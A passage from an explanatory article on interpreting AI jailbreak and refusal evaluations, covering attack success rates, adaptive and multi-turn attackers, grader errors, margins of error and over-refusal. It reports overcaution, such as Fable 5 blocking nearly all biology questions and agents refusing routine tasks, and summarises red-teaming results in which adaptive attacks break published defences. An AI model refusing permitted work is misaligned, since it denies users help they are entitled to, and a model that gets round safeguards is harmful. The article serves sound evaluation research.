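On the second set, the new model seems to have solved a problem the old one couldn't handle at all, while on the third it seems to have become completely defenceless. In practice, related models fail on many of the same prompts, so the distortion is usually smaller.

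OpenAI's test is less extreme than this. OpenAI told its attackers to jailbreak earlier models, but it doesn't say that it kept only the prompts that worked. Sol resisted 59% of the cybersecurity prompts, so the set includes many that don't break it. Because the attackers targeted earlier models, Astra gets to "move last", as *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts it. The table can't show how much of Astra's lead comes from this.

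Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish direct attacks, which an attacker develops against the model being tested, from transfer attacks, developed on a different model. OpenAI's fixed prompts are close to direct attacks on the older GPT models but are transfer attacks on Astra. Transfer attacks are usually weaker, so the older models in the table faced a harder test than Astra did.

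The same problem can affect comparisons between developers. Testing with a list of prompts that broke GPT models will tend to make Claude look more resistant by comparison, and vice versa. A fairer test would use prompts that weren't aimed at either model, or put equal effort into attacking each one separately.

OpenAI's adaptive test is fairer to Sol in this respect because the attackers adapt to each model. Astra also did better than Sol on this test, so the choice of prompts doesn't fully explain the improvement. But Mowshowitz notes that Astra's worst-case score on the test is still far from 100%, whereas the fixed biology prompts almost never worked on Astra.

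### What a held-out attacker can fix

A second bias can inflate the newer model's score. If the developer trained the model on attacks from a particular attacker, testing it on more attacks from the same attacker partly measures how well it learned to recognise that attacker's habits. A held-out attacker is one that the developer uses only for testing, not training.

Half of the prompts in each of OpenAI's fixed sets came from a held-out attacker, but the table gives only one score for both halves together. Astra failed on 2.7% of the high-risk biology prompts. Even if every failure was in the held-out half, it failed on 5.4% of that half. So Astra did well on the held-out biology attacks, resisting at least 94.6% of them.

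The limit is looser in cybersecurity, where Astra failed on 8.5% of the prompts overall and so could have failed on as many as 17% of the held-out half. Separate scores for the two halves would show how well the training carries over to new attacks. If Astra did much worse on the held-out half, much of the gain would be limited to attacks it had practised on.

Testing a model against an attacker held out of training is less informative if that attacker resembles the ones used in training. Two AI attackers built from similar models and given similar instructions are likely to find similar weaknesses, so a model trained against one has in effect been trained against the other. OpenAI doesn't explain how the held-out attacker in the static test differs from the training attackers. It says the held-out attackers in the adaptive test were quite different, which makes that result better evidence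 about unfamiliar attacks. But OpenAI built those attackers too, and an outsider might try an attack that none of them would.

Using a held-out attacker also doesn't change which models the attacks target. The held-out attacker that produced half of the fixed prompts had the same instructions as the other attackers, so Astra still faced attacks designed for its predecessors.

### From one attempt to many

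Even with the same prompts, two tests can give very different results if one allows more attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

The formula applies to one request at a time. A model might have a 20% chance of complying with one request and almost no chance of complying with another. To get the rate for a whole test, a tester has to calculate the chance for each request and then average the results. For all three invented models below, attacks succeed 1% of the time on the first attempt.

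| How the model fails | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every request has a 1% chance of breaking each time | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| One request in ten has a 10% chance each time, and the rest never break | 1% | 6.5% | 10% | 10% |
| One request in a hundred always breaks, and the rest never do | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The top and bottom rows are the two extremes. For a given first-attempt rate, the later rate is highest when every request is equally vulnerable and lowest when each request either always breaks or never does, because repeating an attack that has already succeeded doesn't raise the rate. A 1% rate on one attempt could therefore become anything from 1% to 63% after 100 attempts. Without the full curve, a reader can't work out a more persistent attacker's success rate from the single-attempt figure.

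The ranking of two models can even reverse as the number of attempts grows. Suppose model A always fails on 2% of requests and never on the others, while model B has a 0.5% chance of failing on each attempt at any request. On the first attempt, model B's failure rate is a quarter of model A's. By the fifth attempt, model B has the higher failure rate, and after 100 attempts it has failed on about 39% of requests, against 2% for model A.

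Chouldechova and colleagues found evidence that real models can differ in this way. They sent 100 harmful prompts to a model repeatedly at different temperatures, a setting that controls how random its answers are. The average success rate on one attempt stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the success rates of individual prompts varied much more widely as the temperature rose. Retrying adds little at a very low temperature because the model gives almost the same answer each time, but at a higher temperature a prompt that failed may well work on the next attempt. Attacks on a model could therefore have the same single-attempt success rate at two temperatures but very different success rates after 50 attempts.

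Estimating the success rate for a single attempt from the rate for several attempts is just as uncertain. OpenAI published the results of a prompt injection test by Gray Swan, a red-teaming company. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded in 8.5% of scenarios against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. If every scenario were equally vulnerable, Astra's rate for a single attempt would be about 0.6%, but if attacks always succeeded in some scenarios and never in the others, it would be 8.5%. OpenAI's chart also shows the rates for 1 and 10 attempts, so readers don't have to estimate them. Prompt injection is a different danger from misuse by the user, but the same arithmetic applies.

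The grader's mistakes build up over many attempts as well. OpenAI expects its adaptive results to vary more when the number of attempts is high, partly because the grader has to be right every time. If a grader wrongly marked one safe answer in 1,000 as harmful, and its mistakes were independent, a model that never gave a harmful answer would appear to fail on almost 10% of requests after 100 attempts at each.

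Readers also need to know what the developer counts as an attempt. OpenAI's attackers can use several turns within one attempt. Anthropic limits its automated attacker to 400 calls to the model, which could mean 400 short attacks or 20 conversations of 20 messages each. So Anthropic's limit of 400 calls doesn't correspond to a point on OpenAI's curve.

### Attackers who learn from failure

The formula assumes that every attempt is equally likely to succeed. An adaptive attacker uses each refusal to improve the next attempt, so the success rate can rise faster than the formula predicts, even if the model is equally vulnerable to every request.

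The clearest evidence comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. In the original evaluations, attacks on most of these defences had success rates near zero. When the researchers chose and tuned their attacks for each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, and none of the 12 proved robust.

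A fixed set of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two of the prompt injection defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. The researchers also ran an online competition with over 500 participants, who produced 265 successful attacks on one of these defences and 178 on the other. Participants succeeded in every competition scenario, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none.

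Three of the 12 defences trained the model on examples of attacks, as OpenAI did with Astra. Their failure is a reason to be cautious about any score on attacks that resemble the training examples. It doesn't show that Astra's training failed in the same way, since OpenAI used newer techniques and tested the result with held-out adaptive attackers.

Later work has found the same pattern. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports that a guard that kept a fixed jailbreak's success rate near zero failed in roughly one in three episodes once the attacker could adapt. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites another study in which adaptive attackers got past all eight prompt injection defences tested.

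These results are a poor guide to how often an attack would succeed against a particular product. Nasr and colleagues tested each defence on its own, whereas a product such as Fable 5.2 has several layers of defence and a developer who can respond to new attacks. They also gave the attacker a great deal of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, not how hard that would be. Someone choosing between two products also needs to know how much effort an attack takes, since a defence that takes weeks to break will stop many attackers. The researchers used different benchmarks for different defences, so they warn against ranking the defences by their scores.

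A low attack success rate on fixed prompts is weak evidence of robustness, because an attacker who adapts may still succeed. A high rate is strong evidence of weakness, because a better attacker will easily break a model that old prompts can break. Nasr and colleagues criticise the common practice of reusing lists of known attacks, and their examples include 2025 publications by xAI and Meta's Llama team.

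Tests labeled "adaptive" also involve very different amounts of effort. The attackers in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* could query the defended system for up to 10 rounds, but couldn't use what they learned on one web page against the next. A real attacker could reuse a successful trick on the next target. A model that withstands 10 rounds may not withstand the 400 calls that Anthropic allows, so a reader should check how many attempts were allowed even when a developer calls its test adaptive.

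### Single-turn and multi-turn results from Cisco

Cisco's comparison of 15 closed models shows how much the type of attack can matter for models people use. Cisco is a security vendor, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models need extra protection. But that interest applies to all 15 models, and Cisco gives the size of each test. It sent each model 2,006 single-turn prompts and about 466 multi-turn attacks (6,986 in total), in which the attacker could adapt to the model's answers.

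| Model | Single-turn attack success | Multi-turn attack success | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |

Single-turn attacks succeeded at almost the same rate against Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, which works out to about 44 and 55 successes respectively out of 2,006 prompts. Multi-turn attacks succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4 as against Opus 4.5. If each model faced the average number of these attacks, about 115 succeeded against GPT-5.4 and 52 against Opus 4.5. A buyer who saw only the single-turn results could reasonably have judged the two models equally resistant.

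The multi-turn test must differ from the single-turn test in more than the number of attempts, perhaps in the subjects it covers or the tricks it uses. Amazon's three Nova models resisted attacks better in the multi-turn test, and Nova Lite's attack success rate was 34.74 points lower. With the same requests in both tests, extra turns shouldn't have made attacks less likely to succeed, because the attacker could always have started with the single-turn prompt. So the fivefold rise for Opus 4.5 and the ninefold rise for GPT-5.4 can't be put down to the extra turns alone.

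The model with the lowest rate also changed, from Opus 4.5 in the single-turn test to Nova 2 Lite, at 7.89%, in the multi-turn test. Eight of the 15 models had rates that differed by more than 15 points between the two tests.

These averages can mislead a reader concerned about weapons or cyberattacks. The single-turn failures were concentrated in hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, so a model that swears on request could get a worse overall score even if it refuses every request related to biological weapons. Cisco also tested the models without the system prompts and content filters that a finished product might add.

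Test settings can affect the multi-turn rate more than the choice between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. Turning on reasoning for Grok 4.1 Fast lowered its rate by 44.83 points in an otherwise identical test. The gap between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 was 13.52 points, so a difference in their reasoning settings could explain some or all of it.

A meta-analysis cited by Cisco gives another reason to prefer tests in which the attacker adapts. Ren and colleagues found that scores on static attacks closely track a model's general ability, while scores on dynamic attacks track it much less closely. A newer model may therefore do better on a fixed list of attacks partly because it is more capable, even if its safety training has not improved.

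### Comparing rates from different studies

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates don't support the conclusions people draw from them. They compare this to concluding that a new medical treatment is better because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one. Adding more patients to the trial wouldn't help, because two-year and three-year survival are different measures. Attack success rates after one attempt and after 100 attempts are also different measures.

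The researchers say a comparison is meaningful if it meets two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the quantities behind the two rates are worth comparing. To check this, a reader needs to know what counted as success, what range of harmful requests the tester meant to cover, and what the attacker knew and could do. The second, measurement validity, is that each test accurately measures what it is supposed to measure. A test could use the right requests and attackers and still fail this condition if its grader regularly mistook safe answers for harmful ones.

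Attack success rates from different documents often fail the first condition. OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreaks succeeded 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, and Cisco's multi-turn attacks succeeded 11.16% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI used fixed prompts on one subject, written to break other models, while Cisco's attackers could respond to Opus's replies and covered a wider range of subjects. The difference between the two rates therefore doesn't show which model is more robust.

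Two models can sometimes be compared even when they were tested under different conditions. Suppose models A and B face the same requests, attacker and grader, but with different attempt budgets. Model A complies with 5% of requests within 100 attempts, and model B with 10% on the first attempt. Model A must be more robust at both budgets, because its rate after one attempt can't be above 5% and model B's rate after 100 can't be below 10%. If model A had instead complied with 10% within 100 attempts and model B with 5% on the first, either model could be more robust.

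## Checking the grader and the margin of error

Even when testers use the same attacks and the same number of attempts on two models, a grader has to decide which answers count as harmful. The grader may be a person, a search for refusal phrases or another AI model, and its mistakes directly affect the attack success rate. The rate also has a margin of error, because a tester can try only a sample of the possible requests and often records only one answer to each.

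### Three rules, three verdicts

A grader can check whether the model refused, whether it did what the user asked, or whether its answer could help someone cause harm. These rules can lead to very different grades. In an invented example, a user asks for a fake news report claiming that a town's tap water is unsafe. The model replies with a story in which ducks have seized the reservoir and filled it with lemonade, and adds that the story is made up.

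| Scoring rule | How it applies to the duck story | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Any answer that isn't a refusal counts as a success | The model didn't decline | The attack succeeded |
| Score from 1 to 5 for doing what the user asked | It is a report about the town's water, but not a believable one | 3 out of 5, a partial success |
| Only an answer that could plausibly cause harm counts | Nobody would stop drinking the water because of it | The attack failed |

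Converting scores from 1 to 5 into a success rate also requires a cutoff. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied two cutoffs to the same set of scores. Counting every answer that scored 3 or more gave an attack success rate of 4.6%, while counting only the 5s gave 1.3%.

The researchers also had eight common graders judge the same 1,040 answers from two older Meta models under the same attack. One researcher labelled the answers by hand for comparison. Six graders put the two models within a point of each other, but the other two disagreed about which model was weaker.

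| Grader | Attack success, Llama 2 | Attack success, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 attacks that the researcher counted as successful against Llama 3, mostly requests for fake news or fake reviews. OpenAI's moderation tool instead flagged 34 Llama 3 answers that the researcher hadn't counted. Nearly all of them were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons.

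Large differences were much less sensitive to the choice of grader. When Wan and colleagues compared this attack with a far stronger one, all eight graders rated the stronger one at least 58 percentage points more successful. GPT-6 Astra's lead of about 90 points over GPT-5.6 Sol on biology jailbreaks would probably still appear with a mediocre grader, but a lead of three or four points might not.

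### How well graders agree with people

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compares six graders that jailbreak researchers often use. Five rely on a general AI model to read the answers, and Mu used the same model for all five so that any differences between them would come from the grading method. The sixth, HarmBench, uses its own specially trained classifier.

Mu tested the graders on two sets of answers that people had already labelled. JailbreakQR has 400 answers, including refusals. JailMeter-Eva has 330 answers, 73 of them labelled as successful jailbreaks. It has no outright refusals, which makes it harder to grade.

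JADES matched human judgments most often, on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second. It splits a harmful request into smaller questions, scores how well the answer deals with each one, and combines the scores. The grader published with StrongREJECT checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the answer is. It came second, with 89.5% and 93.0%, followed by HarmBench.

JailbreakBench and JailbreakRadar did noticeably worse. JailbreakBench asks an AI model for one overall verdict, and on JailMeter-Eva it agreed with people 85.5% of the time. A grader that called every answer a failed jailbreak would have agreed 78% of the time. Mu's figures imply that JailbreakBench reported 85 successes, including 30 that people had labelled failures, and missed 18 of the 73 that people had labelled successes. These errors partly cancelled out, so the overall jailbreak success rate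 it reported would have been 26%, close to the 22% that people found. They might not cancel out on another model's answers.

One team created both the JADES grader and the JailbreakQR dataset, and another created both JailMeter, also one of the six graders, and the JailMeter-Eva dataset. This is a reason for caution, because a grader and a dataset from the same team may share assumptions about what counts as a jailbreak. But JADES also came first on JailMeter-Eva, so shared assumptions can't fully explain its lead.

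Even the best grader can distort a low attack success rate. JADES wrongly counted 5.8% of the failed jailbreaks in JailbreakQR as successes. If it misjudged the same share of failed attacks on a model that resisted 99% of attacks, the measured rate would be nearly 7% instead of 1%.

When a developer reports a very low failure rate, successful jailbreaks that the grader misses are a bigger concern than false alarms. Astra failed on 2.7% of high-risk biology jailbreaks, so false alarms can have raised that rate by at most 2.7 percentage points. But a grader that missed nine out of ten harmful answers would turn a true failure rate of 27% into 2.7%, an error of 24.3 points.

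### Small graders that miss successful jailbreaks

Some graders do miss that many. *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) studied the small open-weight models that researchers often use as graders because they are free to run and don't change. Eight graders of various sizes sorted the same 900 answers into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. The table gives the counts from four of the graders for answers by Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight Google model.

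| Grader | Refusal | Evasion | Compliance | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 720 | 180 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 558 | 334 | 8 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 644 | 121 | 128 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 607 | 114 | 179 | 0 |

As a grader, Llama 3.1 8B didn't find any successful jailbreaks, yet it agreed with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Bin Safi's reference grader, on 78% of the answers. Most of the answers were refusals, so a grader that labelled everything a refusal would have agreed on about 72%.

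Excluding Llama's zero, the highest compliance rate was 22 times the lowest. On answers from a second model, the highest was 25 times the lowest (24.8% against 1.0%). The reference may also be too lenient, because human labels on a sample of the Gemma answers implied a compliance rate of about 28%, roughly twice the reference's.

The small graders mostly mislabelled compliance as evasion. Their instructions defined evasion as drifting into fiction, general overviews or disclaimers without giving harmful detail. Many attacks asked for an answer in one of those styles, and the graders seem to have judged the style and overlooked the harmful content.

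Counting how often a grader uses each label can reveal that it is missing compliant answers, without any human labelling. A grader that labels 180 answers as evasions and none as compliant may be right, but someone should read the evasions. If other competent graders find many compliant answers in the same set, the first grader is probably wrong. Readers can't make this check when a system card gives only a single percentage.

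Small size alone doesn't make a grader unreliable. Bin Safi didn't test models specially trained for grading, and HarmBench's classifier, which is built on a 13-billion-parameter model, did well in Mu's comparison.

### Each developer grades by its own rules

OpenAI grades answers against its own safety policies, and Anthropic tests its models on areas its Usage Policy covers, so identical answers could get different scores.

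Suppose two models give identical answers to 200 requests. Four of the answers are clearly harmful, and another 20 help with dual-use security work. A developer that allows the security work would report a safe response rate of 98%, while one that forbids it would report 88%. If both developers instead reported 95% on the same requests, the one with the stricter rules would have the more cautious model.

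Small decisions about how to classify answers can also change a score. Some answers in Bin Safi's study addressed the opposite of the request, such as explaining how to protect card data when the user had asked how to steal it. Classifying these as evasions instead of refusals raised one grader's share of non-refusals by 8.9 points on the same answers.

Two system cards can also name the same public test but run or score it differently. For its December 2025 GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI removed the StrongREJECT jailbreaks that all its models had consistently handled safely, then used its own policy graders to score responses to the rest. The result can't be compared with a score from StrongREJECT's own grader on the full set. GPT-5.2 Instant scored lower than GPT-5.1 Instant on OpenAI's version, and OpenAI attributed some of GPT-5.2 Instant's errors to the grader.

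### Reading a 95% interval

Even with a perfect grader, the choice of requests leaves some sampling error. For a rate *p* measured on *n* separate requests, the 95% interval is roughly:

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If a model declines 190 of 200 harmful requests, its measured refusal rate is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 92% to 98%. If the tester repeatedly drew new batches of 200 from the same source and calculated an interval for each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the model's true refusal rate for requests of that kind. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many requests.

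The margin of error doesn't account for an inaccurate grader or for prompts chosen to break one of the models. With either problem, a tester who used enough prompts could get a very small margin of error around the wrong number.

Two models' intervals can overlap even when the difference between the models is unlikely to be due to chance. Suppose model A resists 92% of 400 attacks and model B resists 87% of another 400. Their intervals run from about 89% to 95% and from 84% to 90%, so they overlap slightly. The margin for the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins (2.7 and 3.3 points), or about 4.2 points. The difference is therefore 5 points, give or take 4.2, which excludes zero. If both models face the same attacks, a tester can usually be more precise by looking at the attacks on which the models' results differ.

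Long tables produce some differences by chance. If a card compares two equally robust models on 20 subjects, about one of the 20 differences should fall outside its 95% margin even though none is real. Wan and colleagues therefore adjusted their results for the number of comparisons. The gap the HarmBench classifier measured between the two Llama models would have been statistically significant on its own, but it wasn't after the adjustment.

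### When a test finds no failures

The formula doesn't work when a model never fails, because it gives a margin of zero. A better approach is to ask how high the true failure rate could be without making a perfect result very unlikely. If the attacks are independent, a model with a true failure rate of 2% has a probability of 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5%, of resisting all 150. A model with no failures in 150 tests could therefore still have a true failure rate of about 2%. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 similar attempts would succeed about 20 times.

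If a model fails none of its tests, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives a rough upper limit on its true failure rate. Thirty tests without a failure allow a true rate of up to about 10%, and 3,000 allow up to about 0.1%.

The rule of three works only if the tests are a random sample of the attacks that matter. Anthropic's private bug bounty for Fable 5 received 2,000 submissions and no jailbreaks, which gives an upper limit of 3/2,000, or 0.15%. But the submissions weren't a random sample of what later attackers would try, so 0.15% isn't a reliable upper limit on their success rate.

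OpenAI gives a similar warning about one of its alignment tests. It gave Astra extremely hard hacking exercises and planted an easier target that the model was not supposed to attack. Astra never attacked the easier target, but OpenAI cautions that the test covers only two planted services and provides limited evidence about other tasks.

### When the same prompt gets different answers

A model can refuse a request once and comply the next time. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, collected ten answers to each of 10,329 attack prompts from 20 open-weight models. They scored each answer from 0 for safe or irrelevant to 1 for fully harmful. Most prompts got the same score every time, but nearly one in five had scores ranging from 0 to 1. A tester who collected only one answer to each of those prompts could have recorded either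 extreme.

Answers also vary when the requests contain no jailbreak. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open-weight models, using 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests got different verdicts across the 20 runs. Even at a temperature of zero, which should remove nearly all randomness, 5% to 12% still did, partly because the grader was inconsistent. For Llama 3.1 8B, the verdict on a single answer matched the verdict from repeated testing 92.5% of the time.

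Larsen classed 89% of copyright requests as unstable, compared with 22% of hacking requests and none of the self-harm requests. All these models are older or much smaller than Astra or Fable, so the percentages may not apply to frontier models.

Much of this variation cancels out over a large test. Bin Safi's reference grader judged each answer three times and gave inconsistent verdicts on 12.1% of one set of 900, but the overall compliance rate differed by only 0.4 points between the three passes. Small samples are far less stable. In an early trial with 20 answers, the 95% interval ran from about 22% to 74%, so readers could learn very little from a system card row based on 20 prompts.

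Repeating the same requests adds less information than testing new ones. Suppose a tester sends 100 requests ten times each and the model fails 5% of the time. Treating these as 1,000 separate tests gives a margin of error of 1.4 percentage points. But if the model always treats a given request the same way, the repeats add no information, and the margin is 4.3 points. To judge the margin, a reader needs both the number of different requests and the number of answers to each.

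## Weighing refusals of harmful requests against refusals of harmless ones

A model that refuses everything has a perfect refusal rate on harmful requests, and a model that becomes slightly more cautious about everything raises its rate without getting any better at recognising harm. A refusal rate should therefore be read alongside an over-refusal rate for the same subject, preferably from the same test.

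### Plotting both rates

Readers can compare two models by plotting the share of harmless requests each one answers on the horizontal axis and the share of harmful requests it refuses on the vertical axis. The ideal model would be in the top right corner. A model that refuses everything is in the top left, and one that answers everything is in the bottom right. Models that refuse at random fall on the straight line between those two corners, so only distance above the line shows that a model can tell the two kinds of request apart.

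A model above and to the right of another is better on both measures. A model above and to the left refuses more of the harmful requests but also more of the harmless ones, so choosing between the two means doing worse on one measure to do better on the other. OpenAI's biology results for models without their outside safeguards include both cases.

| Model | Severe requests handled safely | Dual-use requests handled safely | Harmless requests refused |
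|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 95.8% | 92.6% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 91.1% | 1.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.8% | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 99.8% | 98.0% | 3.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 98.5% | 96.2% | 4.2% |

Astra did better than GPT-5.5 Thinking and Luna in every column. It refused twice as many harmless requests as GPT-5.6 Sol, but gave unsafe answers to only 0.2% of severe requests, compared with 5.7% for Sol. OpenAI gives no confidence intervals here either, so differences of about a percentage point could be due to chance.

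The Astra card also has a chart of this kind for safety in general, where Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both harmful and harmless requests. This is consistent with the biology results, because a model can refuse fewer harmless requests overall and still refuse more of them in one subject.

Luna shows why over-refusal rates matter, because OpenAI says a wider tendency to refuse may have raised some of the model's jailbreak scores. The biology results are consistent with this. Luna had the highest over-refusal rate of the three GPT-6 models there, though it was still less robust than GPT-6 Sol against biology jailbreaks. Luna's lead over GPT-6 Sol in cybersecurity is harder to judge, because OpenAI's table of cybersecurity refusals has no row for harmless requests.

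### SecureBio's test of Astra

SecureBio measured both refusal rates with Astra's safeguards on, using its own test, BioTIER. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote 542 requests for the test and sorted them into three sets (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, *BioTIER*, 2026).

| Set | Requests | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| The narrowest and most dangerous topics | 249 | No general user |
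| Dual-use biomedical research | 149 | Verified researchers |
| Harmless biology, including general questions about risky topics | 144 | Everyone |

The first two sets together contain the 398 requests that a model should refuse when they come from the general public. Astra refused 82.9% of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2%. Astra answered 95.3% of the harmless requests, and GPT-5.6 Sol answered 99%. If SecureBio used the full test, Astra refused about 66 more harmful requests than GPT-5.6 Sol and about 5 more harmless ones. The 16.7-point difference on harmful requests is well beyond its margin of error of roughly 6 points, but the 3.7-point difference on harmless requests is within its margin of roughly 4 points and could be due to chance.

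The card gives only a combined figure for the two harmful sets, of which GPT-5.6 Sol refused 82.9%. It didn't refuse about 134 harmful requests, fewer than the 149 in the dual-use set, so it could have refused all of the most dangerous requests or answered many of them. The same uncertainty applies to the roughly 68 that Astra didn't refuse. The test also uses only direct requests, without jailbreaks.

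A model can refuse more harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* compares 52 models, which refused from under 10% to almost 100% of the harmful requests. Many answered all the harmless requests, and all answered at least 75% of them. The strictest models tended to answer fewer harmless requests, but most of the ones they wrongly refused were close to dangerous topics. When Google added refusals to the Gemini 3.1 Pro API, the model's refusals of harmful requests rose by almost 30%, and it answered just as many harmless ones as before.

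Models may score high on harmless requests partly because the requests are easy. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), each of 13 models answered between 97.2% and 100% of them, so this part of the test barely distinguishes the models.

False refusals can be far more common in agent tasks. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* describes an experiment in which agents judged whether to accept a biology task. One GPT-5.5 setup refused 60% of the routine tasks. Two-thirds of those refusals came from an API filter that acted before the model could decide.

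xAI reports that its Grok 4.6 was the only system to score above 50% on LatchBio's main test both at refusing disguised hazards and at completing routine work. That threshold is low, because a system that refused half of all tasks at random would score about 50% on the first measure and could approach 50% on the second. LatchBio found no mistaken refusals by Grok 4.6 on its other biology tests, whereas other models sometimes refused work such as designing cancer vaccines.

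### Combining the two rates

Some testers combine the rates into a single score. RefusalBench, published online by appliedscientific, uses Youden's J, which is the share of harmful requests refused minus the share of harmless requests refused. A model that refuses everything or answers everything scores 0, and one that refuses every harmful request and no harmless ones scores 1. On SecureBio's figures, Astra would score 0.78 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.65.

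Youden's J gives a percentage point of harmful requests refused the same weight as a percentage point of harmless requests refused, although harmless requests are far more common in real use. Suppose users send a million biology requests, of which 100 are harmful, and the models refuse them at the rates SecureBio measured. Astra would refuse about 17 more harmful requests than GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 37,000 more harmless ones. Preferring Astra would mean accepting more than 2,000 unnecessary refusals for each extra harmful request refused.

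That trade-off could still be a good one for a request about a pandemic virus, but it would be a poor one for a request about a minor scam. In real use, the model would probably refuse fewer harmless requests than in this example, because SecureBio deliberately included harmless questions that are easy to mistake for dangerous ones.

### Fable 5's false alarms

In June, Anthropic reported a much lower trigger rate for Fable 5's safeguards than the outside results collected in *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* showed.

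| Who measured it | What they counted | Share refused or rerouted |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sessions of all kinds | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | Tasks in a general index of ability | About 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long agent tasks | About 35% |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

All four figures can be right because they measure different things. Most people use Fable for work that has nothing to do with biology or hacking. If 4% of sessions involved those subjects and the classifiers flagged all of those sessions and no others, the flag rate would be 4% overall and 100% within those subjects.

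Long tasks also give the classifiers more chances to trigger. If each step had an independent 1% chance of triggering a classifier, a 43-step task would have a 35% chance of doing so at least once. The subject matter also contributed, since the classifiers flagged science questions in Agents' Last Exam as biology or cybersecurity.

A small test by seconds0, an online tester, suggests that many of the flagged requests were harmless. Fable 5 blocked 43 of 120 academic multiple-choice questions, including all 15 on high-school biology but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The result fits Anthropic's later statement, in August, that it had intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

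The Fable 5 card could give a reader the opposite impression. It reports "very low rates of over-refusal", but for requests about Anthropic's general usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. Someone choosing a model for a biology class would need the biology classifier's false-alarm rate instead.

*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the June review, defends the strict launch by arguing that without it, users would in practice have gotten the older model all the time instead of 5% of the time. This is persuasive for a programmer who rarely triggers the classifiers, but a biologist gained much less because nearly every biology question went to the older model. The argument also assumes that Anthropic couldn't safely have released Fable with narrower classifiers.

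The launch figures are now out of date because the August update cut biology handovers to a weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. The update mostly helped with everyday health questions, education and clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design were still handed over, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research.

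Anthropic reports that the cybersecurity safeguards on Fable 5.1, released in September, raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but more than Opus 5's do. It gives no rates with these comparisons, but readers can look for them in the card's chapters on defensive coding (chapter 3) and harmless requests (chapter 4). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the newest Fable's biology and cybersecurity safeguards as strong, and mentions wider access to Mythos for vetted organisations. Neither point shows how often a harmless request triggers a classifier, so the June percentages shouldn't be applied to Fable 5.2.

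### Partial answers

Both error rates depend on classifying each answer as either a refusal or help, but OpenAI trains its models to give safe completions, which may partly refuse and partly help. If a user asks how to produce a toxin in large quantities, the model might explain what the toxin does to the body and why the law restricts it, but leave out the production method. OpenAI would count this answer as safe. SecureBio counts an answer as a refusal if a panel of AI models judges that it doesn't substantively address the request, so it might or might not count this one as a refusal.

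This and the difference in requests may help explain why GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in SecureBio's biology test than in OpenAI's. SecureBio noted that the model's non-refusals, which made up 33.8% of its responses, varied substantively in risk. Some could be general answers that wouldn't help anyone build a weapon, while others could be dangerous.

Partial answers can also fail legitimate users without showing up in a simple over-refusal rate. For example, a student who gets two paragraphs of warnings and one useful sentence has still received an answer. OpenAI's general safety chart is better because it measures helpfulness on legitimate requests, and OpenAI also checks for excessive or judgmental caveats. To compare two models that both give safe completions, a reader needs to know how much useful content legitimate users got as well as how often each model declined.

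### Where to draw the line in science and security

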